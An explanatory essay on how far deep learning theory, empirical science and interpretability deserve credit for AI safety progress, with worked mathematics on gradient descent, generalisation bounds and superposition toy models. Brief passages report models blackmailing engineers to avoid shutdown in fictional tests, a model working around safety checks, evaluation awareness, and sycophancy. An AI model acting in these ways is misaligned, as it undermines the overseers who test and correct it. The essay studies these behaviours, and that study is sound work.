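# Crediting AI safety progress to theory, empirical science or interpretability

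## The dispute and the background it needs

Deep learning is the method behind today's chatbots, coding agents and image generators. Engineers build a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers, and a computer adjusts those numbers on enormous quantities of examples until the outputs are good. No one can fully explain why the method works so well. Deep learning theory uses mathematics to explain and predict how neural networks train and behave. AI safety research aims to make AI systems behave well and to find out when they do not. Researchers disagree about whether the theory has helped the safety work, in large part because they mean different things by "theory", "safety" and "helped".

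In April 2026 Simon, Kunin and twelve colleagues, most of them at American universities, argued in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) that such a theory is emerging. They proposed calling it learning mechanics and wrote that theory is already useful. A reviewer who posts as LawrenceC on the Alignment Forum, a website where AI safety researchers publish, replied in *Quick Paper Review* (2026) that the field "has yielded little practical fruit".

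The two sides are closer on the facts than this sounds. Simon and colleagues concede in their introduction that theory plays little role in the daily practice of deep learning, and the uses they list are mostly ways to train models better or more cheaply. They expect theory to help with safety in the future. LawrenceC grants an exception for the rules engineers use to scale up training settings. The two sides disagree partly about how to count contributions.

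### Training a network

The adjustable numbers in a network are its parameters, or weights, and a large model has many billions of them. Write the network as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ stands for all the parameters together. Simon and colleagues break a training run into four components. There is the network, and there is a dataset of inputs, each with a desired output. There is a loss, L(θ), a single number that measures how far the network's outputs fall from the desired ones. And there is a rule for changing θ. The basic rule is gradient descent. The parameters start at random values. At each step the computer works out the gradient ∇L(θ), which is the list of slopes showing how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly, and then moves every parameter a little way against its slope:

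θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − η ∇L(θₜ)

The learning rate, η, sets the size of the step.

A network with one parameter shows the procedure. Let f(x; θ) = θx, let the only training example be x = 2 with desired output 6, and let the loss be the squared error, (2θ − 6)². If θ starts at 1, the output is 2, the loss is 16 and the slope is −16. With η = 0.05, the first step raises θ by 0.8 to 1.8, and the loss drops to 5.76. The next step raises θ to 2.28, and the loss drops to about 2.07. Further steps bring θ arbitrarily close to 3. A real training run does the same with billions of parameters, usually on a small random batch of the data at each step.

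Simon and colleagues point out that an experimenter can record every weight and every gradient, and that the obstacle to a theory is complexity. The engineer also has to choose hyperparameters, which are settings that gradient descent does not adjust, such as the learning rate and the width of the network. Engineers have mostly found good values for these by trial and error.

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability for each possible next word or word fragment. To write, it picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats. Its loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that came next, so a probability of 25% gives a loss of 1.39 and a probability of 50% gives 0.69. Developers first train the model to reduce this loss on huge collections of text, a stage called pre-training. According to the *International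 AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting base model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions or refuse dangerous requests. Developers train it to do both in a second stage, post-training.

### What developers do for safety

The main post-training technique for shaping behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In its classic form, people mark which of two answers to the same prompt they prefer. Developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. They then train the language model further so that its answers score higher with the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point.

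Approval is a flawed stand-in for good behaviour, though. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a user who shares a haiku with the wrong number of syllables and gets only praise. Researchers call this sycophancy. The report also notes that human raters often can't judge an answer, for instance on whether a particular elderly patient should take a blood thinner.

Some developers also train on written principles. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) set out in detail the values Anthropic intends its Claude models to have, and they say the document plays a crucial role in training. To make models safer, developers can also filter dangerous material out of the training data or use adversarial training, in which they collect prompts that trick a model into misbehaving and train it to handle them properly.

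Behavioural evaluation checks a model by giving it tasks and looking at what it does. Some evaluations are fixed sets of questions, while others test for dangerous skills, such as help with cyberattacks. In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as attackers and look for failures. Testers also put models in invented situations. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which models from across the industry, placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. A clean result on any of these tests may only mean that nobody found the problem, and models have become better at recognising when they are being tested.

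Developers keep checking a model while people use it. They run filters over its inputs and outputs, and they monitor the reasoning text that many models write before answering. Before a release, they assemble the evidence in an audit and publish much of it in a system card. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, runs to more than 200 pages. It covers an automated behavioural audit, a review of the training data, the model's internals, and tests by outside groups, including the research organisation METR. Staff who monitored the model's use inside the company caught it working around safety checks in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs they monitored. These practices are recent. According to Kutasov and colleagues, the Claude 4 family, released in 2025, was the first for which Anthropic ran a live alignment assessment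 during training, to check for misbehaviour that originates in the model itself.

### Three kinds of work that compete for the credit

Theorists start from the training rule and derive its consequences. Full-sized language models are too complicated to solve, so theorists solve simplified networks exactly or ask what happens as a network becomes infinitely wide. Earlier theorists looked for worst-case guarantees, but real networks learn better than those guarantees could explain. Researchers in learning mechanics instead try to accurately predict average, large-scale quantities, such as the loss over a whole training run. The field's best-known practical result is mu-parameterization, a set of rules for changing the learning rate and starting weights as a network grows, which lets engineers find good settings on a small network and use them on a large one.

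The empirical science of deep learning proceeds by experiment. Researchers train many models, vary one thing, measure the result and, where a pattern holds, fit a formula to it. The famous example is the scaling laws, which describe how the loss falls along a smooth curve as models, data and computing power grow. Engineers can plan with the curve whether or not anyone has derived it. Much safety work is done the same way. Researchers change the post-training data, run the evaluations again and keep what helped. Potts, an interpretability researcher at Stanford, thinks safety progress has mostly come from this kind of work. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) he attributes the gains so far to behavioural evaluations, rule-of-thumb adjustments to training, and sound software design. He has no count to support this, but his view carries some weight because he is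 conceding a point against his own field.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained networks work internally. Its practitioners look for features, which are internal signals that track something recognisable in the input, and circuits, which are chains of computation that connect features to behaviour. Simon and colleagues compare interpretability to biology and their own theory to physics, and they describe interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgment. Assessments of how far safety practice has adopted it depend on the date of the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which drew on material published before December 2025, judged that such methods were not common and not known to compete with other ways of evaluating models.

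By November 2026 at least one developer was using interpretability tools in its release audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic audited its Mythos 5.2 model. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each test transcript, and a judge scored how far the model's internal states showed it treating the situation as a test and acting on that. The score reached the threshold in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. It is harder to say what the tools have done for safety than to show that they are in use.

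### Three judgments inside one sentence

The claim that theory contributed to safety combines three judgments. A person can reject it by disagreeing with any one of them, so two people who both reject it may do so for different reasons.

How much credit each kind of work gets depends on how that work is defined, and definitions can shift even within one essay. Defending interpretability against the charge that it has improved nothing, Potts counts free-form, ad hoc analysis of how networks behave as interpretability work. Later, he turns to safety and discusses GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that became excessively flattering in 2025. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced the causes by free-form analysis, and fixed it by changing the post-training and the standing instructions that the model receives before a conversation. Potts concludes that interpretability still has no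 success story in safety, since as far as the public knows nobody found a responsible circuit. But by his earlier, broader definition, the analysis that traced the causes was interpretability, so the episode is a success story. The meaning of "theory" shifts in a similar way, which changes how much credit theory gets.

People can agree that mu-parameterization is theory and that engineers use it, and still disagree about whether it made a difference. LawrenceC argues that engineers can reach the same rules by experiment, or by rough reasoning about very simple networks. If that is right, the theory only saved time and money. This is a dispute about counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the work. Nobody can observe the world without the work, so every estimate of influence rests on an argument about what would have happened otherwise,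 and researchers disagree even about a case as central as human-feedback training.

Assigning credit also requires judging whether a result counts as safety. Mu-parameterization makes it easier to train large models, which might free up effort for careful testing or might just bring more powerful systems sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes human-feedback training both as a way developers refine a base model for use and as a technique for making models safer. Both descriptions are accurate, because the same gradient steps that make a model less harmful also make it a better product. Flattery is a similar case, which Potts calls "safety-adjacent". Anyone who reserves "safety" for the prevention of catastrophes will credit far fewer results than someone who includes all good behaviour.

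### What depends on the answer

Judgments about which approach deserves credit for safety progress influence where money, jobs and research time go. LawrenceC reports that all but three or four independent AI safety research groups gave up long ago on theory for understanding deep learning, and asks whether Simon and colleagues have shown that learning mechanics is a field worth investing in. Simon and colleagues wrote partly to revive interest in theory. They address safety researchers directly, propose that the two communities work together, and close with advice for students who want to enter the field. Potts observes that a field defined too narrowly can lose standing and funding even if its research is unharmed.

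These judgments also affect which problems people pick. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025), a position paper, argues against treating surprising laboratory effects as isolated puzzles. One example is grokking, in which a network suddenly starts to get new examples right long after memorising its training examples. In many prominent cases, there is little evidence that such effects occur in real applications. If that is true of grokking, a theorist could explain it perfectly without producing anything useful to the people who train and test commercial models.

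A poor record so far does not settle what to fund next. Potts asks himself what he would do if his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks. He would spend heavily on adversarial testing now and make a serious long-term investment in interpretability, for when behavioural tests start to fail. He also reminds discouraged colleagues that number theory looked useless until modern encryption, and neural networks until recently. Those examples are real, but he lists only fields that eventually proved useful. A funder would also want to know how many obscure fields never did.

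## What counts as theory

Researchers use "deep learning theory" in at least four senses, listed here roughly from narrow to wide. It can mean proved theorems, quantitative predictions worked out from the training rule, any simplified model or law that explains something, or any general understanding that helps people decide what to do, including non-mathematical arguments.

### Proved theorems and guarantees

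The researchers who built classical learning theory, before deep learning took over, worked to the standard of mathematics. They wanted to know how often a trained model would be wrong on new examples, given how often it was wrong on its training examples. The textbook argument starts with a single function, chosen before anyone looks at the data. If the n training examples are independent draws from the same source as future examples, the function's error rate on them will probably be close to its true error rate. The probability of a gap larger than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). Training, however, picks a function after seeing the data, so the argument has to cover every function the network could turn into. If there are N of those, the probability that at least one of them has a gap larger than ε is at most N times as big. Set that probability equal to δ, the risk of failure one is willing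 to run, and solve for the gap:

ε = √( ln(2N/δ) / (2n) )

The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it can still be useless. A small network with a million parameters, each stored as a 32-bit number, can represent at most 2^32,000,000 different functions, and the natural logarithm of that is about 22 million. With 50,000 training examples, ε is about 15. An error rate can't exceed 1, so the guarantee rules nothing out. Reducing ε to 0.1 would take more than a billion examples.

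If theory means proof, this empty guarantee counts as a full success. The guarantee also has a problem that tighter arithmetic wouldn't fix. In the comments under *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC cites a 2016 result that networks trained in the usual way can memorise randomly labelled examples. Such a network makes no mistakes in training but does no better than chance on new examples. A guarantee that covers every function the network could learn has to cover that one too, so it can't establish much about the same network trained on real labels. LawrenceC concludes that any theory of why networks generalise has to refer to what they are learning.

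Nguyen, in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), defends loose bounds as explanations. Because ε shrinks as n grows, the formula helps explain why networks do better on new examples when they train on more data, much as the central limit theorem explains why bell curves turn up so often. The defence is reasonable, but it gives up the strict standard, because Nguyen values the theorem for explaining a trend, which doesn't require a guarantee.

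Some guarantees bear directly on safety. Nguyen, of Google DeepMind, cites proofs that small changes to an input cannot alter a network's answer. Such proofs are hard to extend to modern architectures, or they require a precise definition of correct behaviour. Correct behaviour can be defined for bounded changes to an image, but nobody has a comparable formula for a chatbot that doesn't mislead its user.

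In a well-known argument against theory, the word also means proof. Advocates of a pragmatic approach to AI safety, who want the field to copy the habits of successful machine-learning engineers, claimed that theory in the "math proofs" sense has largely not worked for making AI more capable, and inferred that it is unlikely to work for safety either. Morgan Rogers objected in the forum discussion that theoretical approaches shaped machine learning for decades, and that researchers dropped them because automated learning gave more capable systems. That history is evidence about which method produces more capable systems, but much weaker evidence about whether theory can shape a system's behaviour, particularly if, as Rogers expects, making systems safe means giving up some capability.

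This is a good objection to the inference, though it doesn't show that proofs would work for safety. Rogers also offers counterexamples, but they use "theory" in a different sense. Rogers writes that researchers have seen failures in real systems that "purely theoretical arguments" had identified beforehand, and that they regularly devise attacks on image classifiers in theory before trying them on real ones. Rogers doesn't name any specific failure or attack, which makes the claim hard to check. More importantly, an argument that a system could fail in some way is usually not a theorem. The pragmatists could accept all these examples and still hold that proofs have not worked.

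The proof standard also leaves out most of what theorists now do. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, uses labels to distinguish theorems, proof sketches, empirical laws and open research programmes. Accepting only the theorems would exclude much of a book presented as a theory of deep learning.

### Quantitative prediction from first principles

Quantitative prediction is what Simon and colleagues want from learning mechanics. In a podcast interview released with their paper, Imbue's *learning mechanics*, Simon calls the old guarantees beautiful and mathematically correct, and doubts that anyone will have an equally complete theory of deep learning for a while. (Imbue is an AI company that funds Simon's research.)

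A good instance of what they want is a result that Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli published in 2014 about deep linear networks, which are ordinary networks without the nonlinear steps between layers. Suppose a task has two separate parts, a strong pattern of strength s = 4 and a weak one of strength s = 1. A two-layer linear network learns each part by multiplying two weights, a and b, whose product should equal s, so the loss for that part is ½(s − ab)². If a and b start out equal and small, and the steps of gradient descent are tiny, the product u = ab changes at the rate

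du/dt = 2u(s − u)

While u is small, it grows in proportion to its size, and faster when s is larger. Solving the equation shows that the network has learned half of a pattern at time (1/2s) · ln((s − u₀)/u₀), where u₀ is the starting value of u. With u₀ = 0.001, the network learns half of the strong pattern by time 1.04 and half of the weak one by time 3.45. A one-layer network, with a single weight for each pattern, learns half of each by about 0.69. The two networks can represent the same functions, so the difference in timing comes entirely from depth. Saxe and colleagues solved the general case under simplifying assumptions about the data and the starting weights. Nonlinear networks often learn simpler functions first too, so this small model may describe part of how they learn.

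Solvable networks like this are one of five bodies of work in which Simon and colleagues see a theory emerging. Theorists also let the width or depth of a network go to infinity, which makes it easier to analyse, just as the gas law PV = nRT is easier to derive for an enormous number of molecules than for a hundred. Some researchers look for simple laws, such as the scaling laws, in measurements. Others separate the effects of hyperparameters, which leaves less to explain. A fifth group studies behaviour that many different networks share. Image generators with different architectures, for example, produce nearly identical pictures when they start from the same random noise. Kunin argues in the interview that without such shared behaviour, every model would need its own theory.

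The paper also lists seven goals for the finished theory. It should start from a first-principles description of training, make unambiguous quantitative statements, and support them with simple, repeatable experiments. It should cover the training process, the internal representations and the final weights in a single picture that is still simple enough to give insight. It should be useful to engineers, and Simon and colleagues hope it will lead to much less tuning, tools for designing datasets, and rigorous foundations for safety work. Its practitioners should be clear about where it breaks down. Current results meet only some of these goals. The linear-network equations do well on the first three, but only for a type of network that, as Kunin notes, nobody would train for practical use.

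A harder test of this standard is the "lazy" limit. The theorists who first worked out how infinitely wide networks train shrank the starting weights in proportion to 1/√width, which is the usual way to keep signals from exploding or dying out. They found that each weight then barely moves during training, although the many tiny movements add up to a large change in the output. The network stays close to a linear function of its parameters:

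f(x; θ) ≈ f(x; θ₀) + ∇f(x; θ₀) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ denotes the initial parameters, and ∇f is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Theorists can use this formula to predict how well the trained network will do on new data, and experiments confirm their predictions. But the network's internal representations barely change during training, so it doesn't learn features.

Finite networks can also be lazy. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment in which a network with 200 hidden neurons learns to imitate one with three. Multiplying the output by 0.1 makes the weights grow and gather around the directions of the three neurons. Multiplying it by 30 still lets the loss fall, but the weights hardly move.

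The lazy limit is theory by this standard because it is derived from first principles and makes numerical predictions that agree with experiment. But it describes most deep learning incorrectly, and Simon and colleagues write that it is probably not the right infinite-width limit to study. However, they cite evidence that fine-tuning a language model (training an already trained model further) happens in a nearly lazy regime. If that holds up, the limit could be a good theory of fine-tuning, and so of part of post-training and safety work, even though it is a poor theory of pre-training.

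The standard also excludes scaling laws, which most people would want to include. No theory can yet derive their exponents from first principles in realistic settings, but engineers use them to extrapolate to models larger than any yet built, and these extrapolations are some of the field's most reliable predictions.

### What the reviewer says prediction misses

LawrenceC's main complaint in *Quick Paper Review* is that learning mechanics research has mostly served to "retrodict known empirical phenomena", meaning that theorists explain what experimenters have already seen. The complaint is weaker when a derivation has no adjustable constants. Reproducing a known curve is then a real test of the theory, because the derivation could have given the wrong number. The complaint still matters a lot for engineering, since someone about to pay for a training run needs the answer beforehand.

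A commenter on the review argued that because sophisticated mathematics has connected so poorly with the most advanced models, the missing complexity probably lies in the data, and researchers should build a theory of data. LawrenceC answered that learning theorists also had sophisticated mathematical tools in 2016 and failed, and that failing again with more mathematics is informative only if there was some reason to expect success. LawrenceC also questioned whether an adequate explanation must exist. Simon and colleagues had already replied to people who want a theory of data instead of a theory of deep learning. They think both are necessary, because a network's abilities depend on the structure in its data and on how training picks up that structure.

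The second complaint matters more for safety. LawrenceC writes that learning mechanics offers no hope of understanding the algorithms that any particular network has learned, and so can't serve as a rigorous auditing tool. This follows from the choice of what to predict. A theory of the loss would treat two language models alike if they had the same loss throughout training, even if one lied to its users in situations where the other was honest.

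Simon and colleagues largely accept this limit. They add a third level, psychology, to their comparison with physics and biology, meaning the study of a model's capabilities, personality and goals. They expect physics to help the other two indirectly. For example, interpretability researchers assume that a feature corresponds to a direction in a network's internal activity, and theorists could work out when that is true. This is plausible, but any benefit to safety would depend on interpretability researchers using the result, and then on developers using the interpretability research.

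Their other replies to sceptics vary in strength. To the objection that theorists have been trying for decades, they answer that the systems worth explaining are recent and easy to measure, and that other sciences also took decades. To the objection that language models are too complicated, they answer that "local theories" of small pieces can still be useful, such as methods for tracing a model's output back to the training examples that influenced it. Both answers give reasons to keep trying, and some results support the second. To critics who argue that AI will understand itself before people do, they reply that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs will probably come from human scientists working with AI, and that human oversight will need a theory humans can read. LawrenceC calls this their weakest answer, mainly because of a disagreement about how useful the present work is.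 The claim about who will make the breakthroughs is also a forecast about AI, and theorists have no special authority on that.

### Models and laws that explain

In the interview published by Imbue, Simon suggests a broader definition of theory. Large AI companies have teams that measure how each hyperparameter has to change with every other one as models grow. A team might plot two quantities on logarithmic axes and find a line with a slope of two, within the error bars. Simon calls this a "protean version of theory" and adds that a theorist can often find a good reason why the slope is two.

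Researchers wanted something between theorems and trial and error before learning mechanics existed. In 2017 Ali Rahimi, a machine-learning researcher, gave a talk that compared the field to alchemy. Yann LeCun, a deep learning pioneer, took it as a complaint about missing theory. In *Yann Response*, he told Rahimi to work on the theory of deep learning, and compared the criticism to blaming James Watt, who improved the steam engine, for not being Carnot, who later explained it. Rahimi answered in *Response to Yann LeCun* that "math for math's sake won't help", and that he was asking for simple experiments and simple theorems that people could use to communicate what they had learned. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017) also clarified that the talk had called for "better empiricism, not more mathematical theories", meaning controlled experiments like those physicists do.

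On an older view in the philosophy of science, a theory is a set of basic laws and everything that follows from them by logic. Deep learning would then have had a complete theory all along. The architecture, the data, the loss and the update rule are all written down, and Nguyen notes that mathematics and code specify a network completely, which isn't true of a cell or a planet. But people still ask for a theory, so they must want something else. On a later view, a theory is a family of models, simplified structures that resemble real systems in some respects. This fits much better with what Simon and colleagues have collected. The field lacks solvable models that resemble real networks closely enough.

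Mary Morgan and Margaret Morrison argued that models are partly independent of theory. Scientists often build a model from bits of theory, data and guesswork, then use it to investigate both theory and the world. If they are right, a successful toy model isn't automatically a success for theory.

LawrenceC and Simon and colleagues disagree about whether work with simple toy models counts as theory, though neither puts it that way. LawrenceC treats such models as an alternative to theory, discounting mu-parameterization partly because engineers could have derived it "heuristically with simple toy models". In the comments under *Quick Paper Review*, LawrenceC gives the example of a multi-layer linear network. But deep linear networks are the leading example in the first of the five bodies of work that Simon and colleagues call theory.

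Toy models of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, raise the same problem. LawrenceC writes that they have arguably been more productive than all of deep learning theory, because at least one leading AI company uses techniques derived from them. The main difference LawrenceC points to is their much simpler mathematics. That is a poor reason to put them outside theory, because easy algebra doesn't make a model explain less. Simon and colleagues advise young theorists to value simplicity and insight over technical complexity.

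The philosopher Nancy Cartwright separated phenomenological laws, which describe what happens in real situations, from fundamental laws, which explain a great deal but are strictly true only of idealised models. The measured slope of two is phenomenological. It correctly describes some real networks, though at first nobody knows why it holds. The equations of the lazy limit are closer to fundamental laws, since they are exact for an idealised network and only roughly right for a few real ones. If Cartwright is right, it may be unreasonable to demand that one formula both describe real networks accurately and explain them.

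It seems fairer to count the slope as theory only once someone has explained it. Theory then gets credit for the explanation, which may have come after engineers were already using the number, and the people who made the measurement keep the credit for it. Counting the slope as theory before then would credit theory with measurements that engineers would have made anyway, and would leave no separate empirical science to compare it with.

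Another problem with counting anything that explains as theory is that explanations are easy to produce. Nguyen points out that several plausible accounts often fit the same behaviour of a network, and that people propose many of them after the fact. Stating in advance what would prove an explanation wrong gives some protection. Simon and colleagues do this for what they call the discretization hypothesis. They suggest that a real network roughly approximates an infinitely large one, much as a computer simulates flowing water on a grid of points, and that larger networks do better because the grid is finer. In the interview, Simon reports a proof for one class of simple models that don't learn features. For other networks the hypothesis is still a conjecture, but they name a result that would refute it: a benefit of finite size that nobody could get in any other way. Many informal explanations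 of why a network behaves as it does have no such test.

### Any general understanding that guides action

In the widest sense, theory includes ideas with no model behind them. Rogers uses this sense when citing failures that people predicted by argument. Some of the help Simon hopes for is also of this kind. In the interview he says theory could give regulators and the public a better language for describing AI systems than the amount of data and computation that went into them. A regulator could benefit from clearer concepts without using equations.

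LeCun uses Watt's steam engine as an example of practice running ahead of theory. In the 1760s Watt realised that a steam engine wasted much of its steam by cooling and reheating its cylinder at every stroke, so he added a separate chamber where the steam could condense. Carnot didn't publish his theory of heat engines until 1824, but Watt already had a general understanding that guided what he built. The widest definition of theory would include that understanding, and LeCun's example would then no longer show practice running ahead of theory.

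In AI safety, the difficult example is Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. It comes from the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about monetary policy. Nguyen uses it to explain sycophancy, the flattery that training for approval can produce. A developer who takes this seriously will check for flattery before release. The law is general, explains a real failure and guides action, but it contains no mathematics of neural networks and would apply just as well to a school that teaches to the test. Counting it as deep learning theory would credit the people who study how networks train with an insight from economics. The record should still include it, because safety researchers rely heavily on arguments like this one to decide what to test for.

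## Toy models: superposition and sparse autoencoders

LawrenceC's main example of simple models outdoing deep learning theory is a network small enough to check by hand. It deals with a basic obstacle to reading a language model's internals, which is that few neurons (the units of the network) respond to one recognisable thing, and many respond to several unrelated kinds of text. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more features than it has neurons by representing them as overlapping directions, each spread across many neurons.

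In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, set out to demonstrate superposition in a neural network, which as far as they knew nobody had clearly done. They trained networks on invented data, so they knew what the features were and could check how each network stored them.

### A network that has to compress

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. Feature i is absent (zero) with probability S, called its sparsity. Otherwise it takes a random value between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. In a language model, a feature might be a mention of a particular person, which nearly all sentences lack. The network squeezes the n numbers into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to recover the originals:

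h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a grid of weights with one column per feature, and column Wᵢ is the direction the network uses for feature i. Multiplying by Wᵀ reads each feature back along its own direction. Two features at right angles don't disturb each other, while two that overlap leak into each other's readings, which Elhage and colleagues call interference. ReLU is a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The list b holds one adjustable constant per feature, and a slightly negative constant removes small false readings. Gradient descent then reduces the squared error, weighted by the importance Iᵢ of each feature:

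L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, the network has to fit two features into a single number. Each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S. The first feature has importance 1, the second has importance I ≤ 1, and the constants b are zero.

One option is to keep the first feature and drop the second, with W = [1, 0]. The network reconstructs the first feature perfectly and always outputs zero for the second, so its only error is the second feature's value, x, when that feature is present. Since x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of x² is 1/3, and the expected loss is Ip/3.

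The other option is to store the features in opposite directions, with W = [1, −1]. The stored number is h = x₁ − x₂, and the readings are ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁). If only one feature is present, both readings are exactly right. For example, x₁ = 0.7 alone gives readings of 0.7 and ReLU(−0.7) = 0. If both are present, say at 0.7 and 0.3, the readings are 0.4 and 0, so each is wrong by 0.3, the smaller of the two values. The smaller of two such random numbers exceeds t with probability (1 − t)², so its density is 2(1 − t), and its average square is

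∫₀¹ t² · 2(1 − t) dt = 2/3 − 1/2 = 1/6

Both features are present with probability p², and the two errors have a combined weight of 1 + I, so the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6. Sharing is cheaper when

(1 + I)p²/6 < Ip/3, which simplifies to p < 2I/(1 + I)

With I = 1 the threshold is 1, so sharing gives a lower loss than dropping a feature whenever the features are sometimes absent. With I = 0.1 the threshold is about 0.18. At p = 0.1, the loss is 0.0033 from dropping the minor feature and 0.0018 from sharing. At p = 0.5, it is 0.017 from dropping and 0.046 from sharing. The loss from a dropped feature is proportional to p and the loss from collisions is proportional to p², so rare features can share space with little loss.

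Sharing can reduce the loss only because of the ReLU. Without it, each reading would be wrong by the full value of the other feature, whether or not both were present. The loss from sharing would then be (1 + I)p/3, which is always more than the loss from dropping the second feature.

Tom McGrath, a researcher at DeepMind, solved this case for all possible weights, again without the constants, and found an arrangement that Elhage and colleagues had missed. When both features are important and usually present, the best weights are both close to 1/√2, and the network outputs roughly the average of the two features as its estimate of each. With I = 1 and weights of exactly 1/√2, the loss is p(1 − p)/3 + p²/12, which is lower than the loss from opposite directions once p exceeds 4/7. The threshold of 1 is therefore correct only for the choice between opposite directions and dropping a feature.

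Elhage and colleagues compared their calculation with trained networks, training ten at each setting as they varied the second feature's importance from 0.1 to 10 and p from 1 down to 0.01. The networks switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, sharing the dimension between the two features, and giving the second the whole dimension. The calculation showed the same kind of jump.

### What happened in larger networks

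Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 20 features and 5 dimensions, making each feature 0.7 times as important as the one before. Without a ReLU, the network kept the five most important features at every sparsity level. With a ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always present, but stored more than five as features became rarer, overlapping the less important ones first and the most important ones last. A network with 80 features and 20 dimensions behaved in much the same way.

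"Toy Models of Superposition" describes a network with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, in which the overlapping features formed regular shapes. Over a wide range of sparsity, each stored feature used half a dimension, because the features sat in opposite pairs as in the two-feature case. At other sparsity levels, they formed triangles (three features in two dimensions), tetrahedra (four in three) and pentagons (five in two). For very sparse inputs, the calculation resembles a known problem in physics and chemistry, that of arranging electrons on a sphere so that they repel each other as little as possible.

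"Toy Models of Superposition" also describes a network trained to compute the absolute value of each feature. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, so 40 neurons would handle 20 features. Given 100 sparse features, the network handled more than 20 with its 40 neurons by having features share neurons. Superposition therefore works for some calculation as well as for storage.

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI independently reproduced the main results. Redwood's researchers also found that the boundaries between regimes moved a good deal when they replaced the ReLU with other functions. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real models but were much less sure about the shapes, which they thought might be partly a quirk of the toy model.

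### From the toy model to sparse autoencoders

Elhage and colleagues had a safety reason for studying superposition. Developers would like to be confident that a model will never deliberately deceive anyone, even in untested situations. A complete list of the model's features would help, because researchers could check which features each computation uses. Superposition prevents them from making this list by going through the neurons one at a time. Elhage and colleagues proposed three ways around this: train models without superposition, find the overlapping directions in a finished model, or combine the two. They described the second as a fairly standard problem that other fields call sparse coding or dictionary learning.

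A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is one way to solve that problem. It is a second network that takes the activations of the first (the numbers one of its layers produces), turns them into a much longer list of feature values, and rebuilds the activations from that list:

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = a + Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here x is now the list of activations, dᵢ is the direction of feature i, and the eᵢ, cᵢ and a are further adjustable numbers. Training reduces the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the feature values:

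‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ ‖dᵢ‖

Because of the penalty, the SAE leaves most features at zero and explains each activation with a few.

In the two-feature network, the activation is the single number x₁ − x₂. An SAE with one feature pointing up and one pointing down would decode 0.4 as the first feature and −0.3 as the second, with the values shrunk slightly by the penalty. This is correct whenever only one feature is present. But inputs of 0.7 and 0.3 also give an activation of 0.4, which the SAE would decode as the first feature alone. No SAE can recover the information lost when different inputs produce the same activation.

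Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge, then at the AI company Conjecture, wrote in a comment on the toy-model paper that its results and strategic argument had inspired them to try SAEs. On invented data with known features, their SAE recovered directions almost identical to the true ones. Their first attempt on a small language model was inconclusive. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), by another group, applied the method to activations from small models such as Pythia-70M, which has about 70 million parameters. Anthropic's interpretability team found readable features in a one-layer model at about the same time.

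Eight months later, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) reported SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet, a model Anthropic was then selling. The largest had about 34 million features. Fewer than 300 were active on an average token (a word or word fragment), and together they accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. To choose settings for these expensive runs, the team measured how the SAE's loss fell with computing power and extrapolated the curve, so the empirical science of scaling laws contributed too.

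Many of the features responded to specific concepts. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, though the team had trained the SAE only on text. Others responded to security flaws in code, flattery, secrecy and biological weapons. Artificially raising a feature changed what the model did. With the flattery feature at five times its highest normal value, the model called a user who claimed to have coined "Stop and smell the roses" an unmatched genius. In another test, the user asked the model to forget a word, and it agreed, though it had no way to forget. When the team raised a feature for internal conflict, the model admitted that it could not forget the word and repeated it. Templeton and colleagues presented these as demonstrations and wrote that they had not shown any feature to be useful for safety in practice.

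### Google DeepMind's tests

Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for such a use in detecting requests with harmful intent, including those that used jailbreaks, which are phrasings meant to trick a model into complying. The standard tool is a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations fitted to labelled examples. They expected a detector built from a few SAE features to work better than a probe on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because it would rely on real concepts and not on chance patterns in the training examples.

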